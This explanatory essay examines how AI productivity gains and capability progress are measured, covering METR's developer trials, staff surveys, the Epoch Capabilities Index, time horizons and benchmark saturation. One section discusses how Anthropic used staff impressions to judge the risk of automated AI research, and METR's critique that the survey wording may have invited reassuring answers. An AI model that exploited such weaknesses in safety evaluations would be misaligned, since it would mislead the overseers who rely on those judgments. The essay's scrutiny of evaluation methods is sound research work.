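
S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

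A negative S means that AI saved time. These were the forecasts and the result:

| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

AI had slowed the programmers down. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and they believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. (The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for that.)

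### Why the programmers misjudged it

They were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both conditions, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. The measured slowdown also comes mostly from hours they logged themselves. But none of them did the same task under both conditions, and their overall impression of AI hardly changed during the study.

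Working with AI may also feel quicker than it is. The researchers labelled a sample of the screen recordings in roughly ten-second steps. When programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. One said that the work "felt like less effort". If two hours of supervising are less tiring than an hour and a half of concentration, people might well remember them as shorter. This is only a conjecture, and another programmer noticed no difference in effort. However, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor after the study, so they probably got something from it besides speed.

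Failed attempts also took up time. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and solving it by hand. Programmers were free to work without AI whenever it was slower, so if they had judged its usefulness correctly, they should have lost almost no time. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown.

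### How far the result applies

The sixteen programmers were an unusual group because they knew their code very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced, and several said AI helped most with tools they had never used. They also knew unwritten things about their projects that the models didn't, such as which odd line of code kept old data working. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

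Other trials did find that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) assigned 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The engineers used Google's internal tools from the summer of 2024, which predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better models alone can't explain the difference. The kind of task and the programmer's familiarity with the code probably matter a lot.

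The slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help a programmer starting a new project in late 2026. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because the programmers were experienced, were being paid to be attentive, and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup. Willison and Karpathy had far better models, but no such measurements to correct their impressions.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

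METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading, and published the results in February (METR 2026). The trial had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The projects were more varied this time, and some were small or new.

Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks when allowed to use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, but the minus sign means that the work took less time. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

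METR also distrusts these numbers because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people choosier.

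An invented example based on his figures shows how this distorts the result. A programmer has ten tasks. Eight are ordinary and take 5 hours each by hand or 4.75 with AI. The other two suit AI well and take 20 hours each by hand or 2 with AI.

| Tasks | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 40 | 38 | −5% |
| Two that suit AI | 40 | 4 | −90% |
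| All ten | 80 | 42 | −47.5% |

If he submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial will show a saving of about 5%, however carefully the researchers randomise them, because they cannot measure the effect on the tasks he leaves out.

Submitting all ten would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose he gives up on the 20-hour tasks whenever he is randomly assigned to work without AI. The tasks he finishes without AI then average 5 hours, and those he finishes with it average 4.2, so the apparent saving is 16% instead of 47.5%. Some programmers were in fact less likely to finish tasks for which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.

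A reanalysis of the data supports METR's account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, and it would probably have helped even more with the tasks they held back.

METR thinks the programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. It also had trouble defining how long a task takes when someone supervises several agents at once or does unrelated work while an agent runs. Its ideas for new trials include shorter, better-paid experiments and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for every task or none. That would stop participants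 from withholding particular tasks, but would deter even more of the people who refuse to work without AI.

### Speed and value

When the people who like AI most won't work without it, researchers have to rely on surveying them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work a person produces with AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the medians of three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

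The invented programmer shows why a reported speedup can be higher than the gain in productivity. He finishes ten tasks in 42 hours that would have taken him 80 by hand, so he can truthfully report working 1.9 times as fast. But without AI he might never have started the 20-hour tasks. He could have finished 8.4 ordinary tasks in the same 42 hours. If all tasks are equally valuable, AI has made him only about 1.2 times as productive (10 / 8.4). Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to its own estimates of work done with Codex. It says that engineers without AI would "build less, or build differently", so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand is an upper bound on the time they saved.

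Trials underestimate the speedup when people withhold tasks from them. Tasks that people take on only because AI reduces the effort lead to overestimates of the value.

METR gives several reasons to treat the survey's numbers cautiously. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the first trial made their estimates more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

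The respondents also estimated in retrospect that their gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3 times. The first METR trial was running that month, and its programmers would have also said that AI helped them, but they were actually slower with it. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong.

### Staff impressions and safety decisions

Estimates like these also inform formal decisions about safety. When Anthropic decides whether its models need stronger safeguards, one risk it considers under its policy is that AI could automate research, including AI research, and make progress dangerously fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of automation as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6.

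Benchmarks were becoming less useful for judging whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could rule out an entry-level researcher's abilities. Anthropic also surveyed 16 technical staff. According to the report, none of them thought Opus 4.6 would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the surrounding software. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

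METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that this survey, on which Anthropic mainly relied, could not support the conclusion. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45%, which is not a very low risk, would have given the same answer as someone who put it at nearly zero.

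METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged only those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

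METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it.)

Programmers in the METR trial overestimated how much AI helped them, while staff in the Anthropic survey had reasons to understate what the model could do. The staff also had to forecast abilities that might appear only after others had improved the software. The same person could make both errors, exaggerating the time a model saved them today while underestimating what it could do in three months.

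Two months later, Anthropic relied on impressions even more openly in its decision about Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote in the model's system card, a technical report published at release, that its research tasks no longer provided evidence that the model fell short. The most important factor in the decision was that staff had used Mythos extensively and it did "not seem close" to replacing them. In a new survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not talk to them. It concluded that Mythos was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

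### Fourfold productivity

Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains from AI that rose quickly. In an earlier study, they reported a 50% boost and said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The median boost was 100% in the February report, and with Mythos, staff estimated that they produced on average about four times what they could without AI. The rise is hard to interpret because Anthropic surveyed different people each time. It said the February estimates were more modest than those from earlier surveys of "superusers", so the choice of respondents can change the results considerably.

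Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "fourfold" meant. It could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write, hold meetings and program at four times their normal speed. The second would be a much larger gain. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guessed with low confidence that the gain in this second sense was about 1.55 times. Anthropic has since said that fourfold is probably somewhat high and, according to The Decoder, cited METR's research on programmers who overestimate their gains.

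### From lines of code to research speed

Lines of code can be used to estimate uplift without relying on users' impressions. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years, although the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold increase would imply for research. He stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some colleagues disagree.

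He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function. Let C be the code a researcher produces, O everything else the researcher does, such as planning experiments and writing up results, and β the share of working time spent on code before AI. Research output Y is then

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding, so β = 0.5, and that AI does nothing for the other half. If code rises eightfold and O stays the same, output rises by a factor of

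8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

The eightfold rise shrinks to less than threefold because code is only one of two inputs. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at roughly the middle of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding (β = 0.3), the factor would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep dividing their time in the same way. Kwa relaxes this with a more general version, in which a number σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When σ is low, the two are like left and right shoes, and when it is high, one can largely replace the other. For each σ, he calculates what must have happened to produce eight times as much code:

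| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code cannot replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made the remaining coding hours extremely productive. If code can replace other work, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. These effects almost cancel out, so the uplift stays close to 2.8. This is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to 8.

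The estimate's weak point is the eightfold increase in code. Kwa considers the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, ten programmers with enough data wrote about 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the remaining code may be of little value. If half of it were worthless, the useful increase would be 2.2 times, and the simple formula would give an uplift of about 1.5, close to Redwood's guess.

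Kwa doubts that the corrections are that large. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so wordier code can't explain most of the later growth. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 times.

The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research. The first METR trial gives reason to doubt this, because programmers who were free to work by hand used AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa acknowledges this but attributes the error partly to inexperience, which would not apply at Anthropic. That may be too generous, because people in the trial who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not, although there were hints of a benefit after 50 hours of use. Kwa also says that coding with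 agents can be fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs.

Even an uplift of 2.83 would not make AI progress 2.83 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Using one estimate of how much labor and computing power each contribute, Kwa calculates that progress would be 1.77 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

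### Right about the change, wrong about its size

A user can misjudge how much a model helps and still be right that it has improved. In the first trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but programmers believed it had taken 80. Suppose better tools cut the real time to 82 minutes, in line with the follow-up's figure for returning programmers, and a programmer underestimates it by the same proportion. He will believe the task took about 55 minutes and claim a 45% saving when the real saving is 18%. But he will be right that the new tools need about 31% less time than the old ones, because the proportional error is the same for both and cancels out when he compares them.

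In this example, the programmer has also gone from losing time with AI to saving it, but he thinks his time savings have simply grown from 20% to 45%.

The error can change from one model to the next, for example when advance praise raises expectations or people give the new model different tasks. But judging whether one model is better than another is easier than estimating hours saved. The 16 staff in Anthropic's February survey gave estimates of their productivity gain from AI that ranged from 30% to 700%, yet none rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. This fits Willison's impression that something important changed in November 2025.

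Anthropic saw the same pattern with Mythos. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and the result looked like a discovery.

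## Is there a scale on which the size of a leap can be measured?

Users can often tell that a new model is better than the old one. To say that this leap was bigger than the previous leap, they also have to compare two differences, which requires a scale on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Statisticians call this an interval scale, and they call a scale that only ranks things an ordinal scale.

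Temperature has an interval scale. Heating a litre of water from 20°C to 30°C takes about as much energy as heating it from 50°C to 60°C, so there is evidence besides the thermometer reading that the two steps are equal. They are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios of Celsius temperatures are not meaningful, though. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes.

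Equal gains in exam marks may not reflect equal gains in ability. If one pupil goes from 40 marks to 50 and another from 85 to 95, both have gained ten marks, but the second may have had to master the hardest questions on the paper. Replacing some easy questions with hard ones would change the size of both gains, though the better pupil would probably still score higher.

A benchmark is an exam for models, so its raw scores have the same weakness. The two best-known attempts to address it are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

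### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a single one can't follow progress for long. The ECI combines many of them into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

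C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise as models improve. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that Chatbot Arena also uses to rank models, but here it compares a model with a benchmark instead of with another model. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Turning the formula around converts a score into a distance:

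C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

With α = 1, a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is about 2 units above it. The models scoring 27% and 88% are therefore about 3 units apart. If the benchmark were twice as steep (α = 2), these distances would be half as large.

The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X scores 27% on an easy test and model Y scores 88%. On a hard test, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%. If α = 1 for both tests, Y is 3 units above X and Z is 1 unit above Y, so Z is 4 units above X. If the hard test were twice as steep (α = 2), Z would be only 3.5 units above X.

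Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, so for the published index Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Mowshowitz defended GPT-5 by arguing that earlier models had already delivered much of its improvement over GPT-4. If the scale's units are reliable, o3 had delivered about 87% of that improvement.

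The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues wanted to see how well the simplest version would work, but they acknowledge that this assumption is not true. Claude models, for example, scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images.

### Time horizons

The time horizon measures capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it for METR. They began by timing skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, such as these:

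| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

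METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. When it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Models then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results. The formula appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

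P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human time, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the part inside the brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. It determines the 80% time horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β is 2, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.86, its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested in 2025.

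A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually much faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary from one one-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

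The human times depend on whom METR timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some jobs from METR's own software projects. An hour on this scale is closer to an hour of work by a capable newcomer than by someone who knows the project.

Better performance can also shorten a model's 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This happened because a single curve has to fit all the tasks. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so removing them made it steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon.

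### Lewis's objection

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that neither measure is a true interval scale of AI capability. He accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better, but he objects to what people infer from the distances between scores.

Part of his argument concerns the shape of the ECI's curve. The logistic curve is a conventional choice, and other S-shaped curves might fit benchmark scores just as well. To see how much this could matter, we can replace it with the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly and which METR has tried for time horizons. The following table counts the step from 27% to 50% as one unit:

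| Rise in score on one benchmark | Logistic curve | Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 27% to 88% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 88% to 99% | 2.6 | 33 |

Both curves rank the models in the same order. They roughly agree on distances in the middle of the range, but near the top their distances differ by a factor of more than ten. Using many benchmarks should reduce the problem, because a model near the top of one is often in the middle of another. Lewis himself considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue, since the overall shape of the ECI chart would hardly change.

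He is more concerned about where benchmarks come from. Researchers design them to distinguish among current models and those they expect soon, so the tests change as the models do. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty, a small improvement in a model will produce a large rise in its score. The ECI can allow for this by giving those benchmarks a higher α, but only if every benchmark follows exactly the same curve once it has been shifted and stretched. If that assumption is wrong, changes in the tests can be mistaken for changes in the models.

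Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. So the kind of capability the index measures may have shifted just as those models arrived. He thinks this could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

He first treats time horizons, in minutes, as a direct measure of progress. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On that scale, the 426-minute step between them was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

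METR plots doublings instead of minutes, which avoids this absurdity. But Lewis suspects that the doublings reflect how people work as much as how AI improves, because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets steadily harder. He finds that each gain of about 6 percentage points in a model's total score on METR's tasks corresponds to one doubling of its time horizon, so a steady rise in score appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

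The same progress can look different on the two scales. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose three successive models score 140, 145 and 150, and the first has a horizon of one hour. The other two would have horizons of about two and four hours. The second improvement is the same size as the first in ECI points but twice as large in hours.

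Lewis also uses an extreme case, a scale that counts how many times a new model has taken first place. If a laboratory reaches a given level through a hundred small releases, the count rises by a hundred, but it rises by only one if the laboratory holds back its improvements and releases them in a single model. Frequent small releases would look like rapid progress even if the total improvement were the same. By Segreto's count, Anthropic released flagship models about four times as often in 2026 as in 2024, which alone would produce about four times as many records a year if each model set one.

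### What order alone can establish

Suppose Lewis is right and only the order of models is reliable. Some claims about releases then lose their support, but others are unaffected.

Two of the four meanings of "inflection point", the level jump and the slope change, depend on the distances between scores. In the invented example of a level jump, the fourth release gained five points and the others two each. Another scale could keep the models in the same order but give every release a gain of two points, which would remove the jump. If only order counts, the data provide no reason to prefer either scale.

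To tell whether a model has crossed a usefulness threshold, we only need to rank models, not measure the distance between them. If a programmer first saves time with the fourth release, that remains true however anyone renumbers the scale. The same goes for the arrival of AGI, provided people agree on a test for it. Willison's claim in January 2026 that Opus 4.5 had crossed a line for him is therefore less vulnerable to Lewis's objection than a claim that the model was the largest improvement in years.

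An ordering is also enough to compare two gaps when one contains the other. Since o3 falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 must be further above GPT-4 than above o3. Mowshowitz's argument that people had compared GPT-5 with the wrong model still holds in this form, but the figure of 87% does not. If one laboratory matches another's model eight months later, that delay can still be measured, because months are an interval scale.

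Lewis allows that people can rank the sizes of some gaps, as well as put things in order, without having exact units. His example is that the gap in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is much larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. The Anthropic staff who compared the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 with the next step were making this kind of judgement. It is most believable when one gap is much larger than the other, and experienced users may well disagree when the gaps are closer in size.

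### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

Time horizons work as an interval scale of doublings only if each doubling is about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

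METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same curve for every model. The fitted curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere. So a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3, and a model that could do the shorter tasks needed to improve only slightly to do the longer ones.

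To check that the bend wasn't just a better fit to known results, they hid whole families of similar tasks and predicted how the models would do on them. The new estimates were better on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction matters more for the history of time horizons than for the models that people called an inflection point in November 2025.

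They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published chart almost perfectly, and more closely than the time horizons they had corrected. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The flat stretch covers only a small part of the range, and a model's estimated ability depends on its results across all the tasks.

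Each additional unit on this ability scale multiplies a model's odds of passing any task by the same factor, so a unit has a definite meaning. This partly answers Lewis, but he anticipates it, arguing that an exact scale for passing a set of tasks is not an exact scale for capability in general, just as someone's odds of answering maths questions are not their ability in maths. Nguyen and Fithian leave this question aside and assume that METR's tasks are representative and that the human times measure what they are meant to measure. They also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks in the data.

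### When a test runs out

When models get almost every problem right, a test can't measure the differences between them, whichever curve is used. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from low scores to this point in just over a year. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models.

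The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch released a revised set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Two are public and excluded from the main scores, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41. Vellum, an AI company that reproduced OpenAI's table of results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, which correspond to 36 and 30 problems.

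With so few problems left unsolved, the distance between models depends on one or two answers. On the logistic scale with α = 1, Astra is 1.7 units above Fable 5.1. If Astra had missed one more problem, its lead would have been 1.0. If it had solved all 41, its lead on this benchmark alone would have been infinite. The ECI avoids infinite scores by using other benchmarks and a method that discourages extreme values, but the Tier 4 result doesn't establish how much better Astra is.

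A test can also be too hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models a budget of $300 for each of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%, so the test could not separate those four. GPT-6 Astra was therefore near the top of the scale on one test and near the bottom on the next.

METR has had the same problem with long tasks. It enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number lasting at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. That was no longer enough by May, when METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* notes that only five of the tasks were that long, and METR now warns that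 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

Longer tasks are expensive partly because people have to do them too. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR typically times about four people on each task, so a single task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, would require 668 hours, more than a quarter of that total. Many attempts at such long tasks would also fail. In the largest of the original task sets, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

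There are obstacles besides money. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR staff described a set of long tasks that they had developed with Epoch AI. Models had apparently mastered part of the set before it was finished. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that if a program can mark a task, a laboratory can use similar tasks to train its models by reinforcement learning. METR would then have to make its tasks more realistic than the laboratories' training material to avoid overestimating what models can do in real work.

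METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement, but here people had to mark the results, which brings back some of the subjectivity that automatic scoring was meant to remove.

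### Why researchers still use these measures

Kwa agrees with many of the criticisms but still defends the main result. He says the long-run rate of growth always mattered much more than the exact horizon of any one model. The time humans need for METR's tasks varies by a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. Even if METR had overestimated the length of all its longest tasks by a factor of two, that would add only about one doubling to the 13. But Kwa also relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so their lengths are estimated. A consistent error in those estimates could distort conclusions about whether progress sped up in 2025, even if it barely affected the long-run trend.

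METR has also checked how much its choices affect its estimates. For Opus 4.6, using reasonable alternative curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. These are large changes for one model, but most of the alternatives gave estimates within METR's already wide margins of error.

The ECI's strengths are that it draws on more varied evidence and predicts results that Epoch did not use to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Someone in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that this breadth makes it better than time horizons for following general progress. Lewis would reply that two measures with similar mathematics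 and kinds of test can share the same distortions. That is a good reason not to count their agreement as independent proof of an acceleration, but it doesn't make the ECI's predictions less useful.

Epoch also acknowledges that other things people care about need not rise in step with the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The ECI identified the leading models, but their scores could not show whether they were good enough for the job.

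Kwa's defence is less useful for judging a single release. In his January note, he estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He said he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

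## Has measured progress sped up?

The error in a single score can be as large as the improvement from one release to the next, so one release is weak evidence about the pace of progress. Several years of releases are better evidence. If models gained about 6 points a year until some date and about 14 a year afterwards, the difference would soon exceed the errors in individual scores. Statisticians call such a date a trend break.

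### How to test for a break

A more flexible curve nearly always passes closer to the scores, even if it is only fitting noise, so the closest fit is not necessarily the best description of the trend. Suppose four successive models score 100, 103, 104 and 107. A cubic curve can pass through all four exactly, while the best straight line misses some by 0.6. For the fifth model, the cubic predicts 116 and the line predicts 109. If that model scores 110, the line was the better description.

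A fairer test is to fit each curve to the early scores only, and then see how well it predicts the later ones. The usual measure of the error is

RMSE = √(average of (predicted − actual)²)

The researcher then adds the next model to the early data, refits every curve and repeats the test until the data run out. The researcher chooses a curve with a break only if the break improves predictions for models not yet used in the fit.

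### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applied this test to four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the other two itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves on each, where y is the score and t is time in years:

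| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A steady pace |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Bent line | A single line, or one with a bend if the data favour it | A change of pace at one date |
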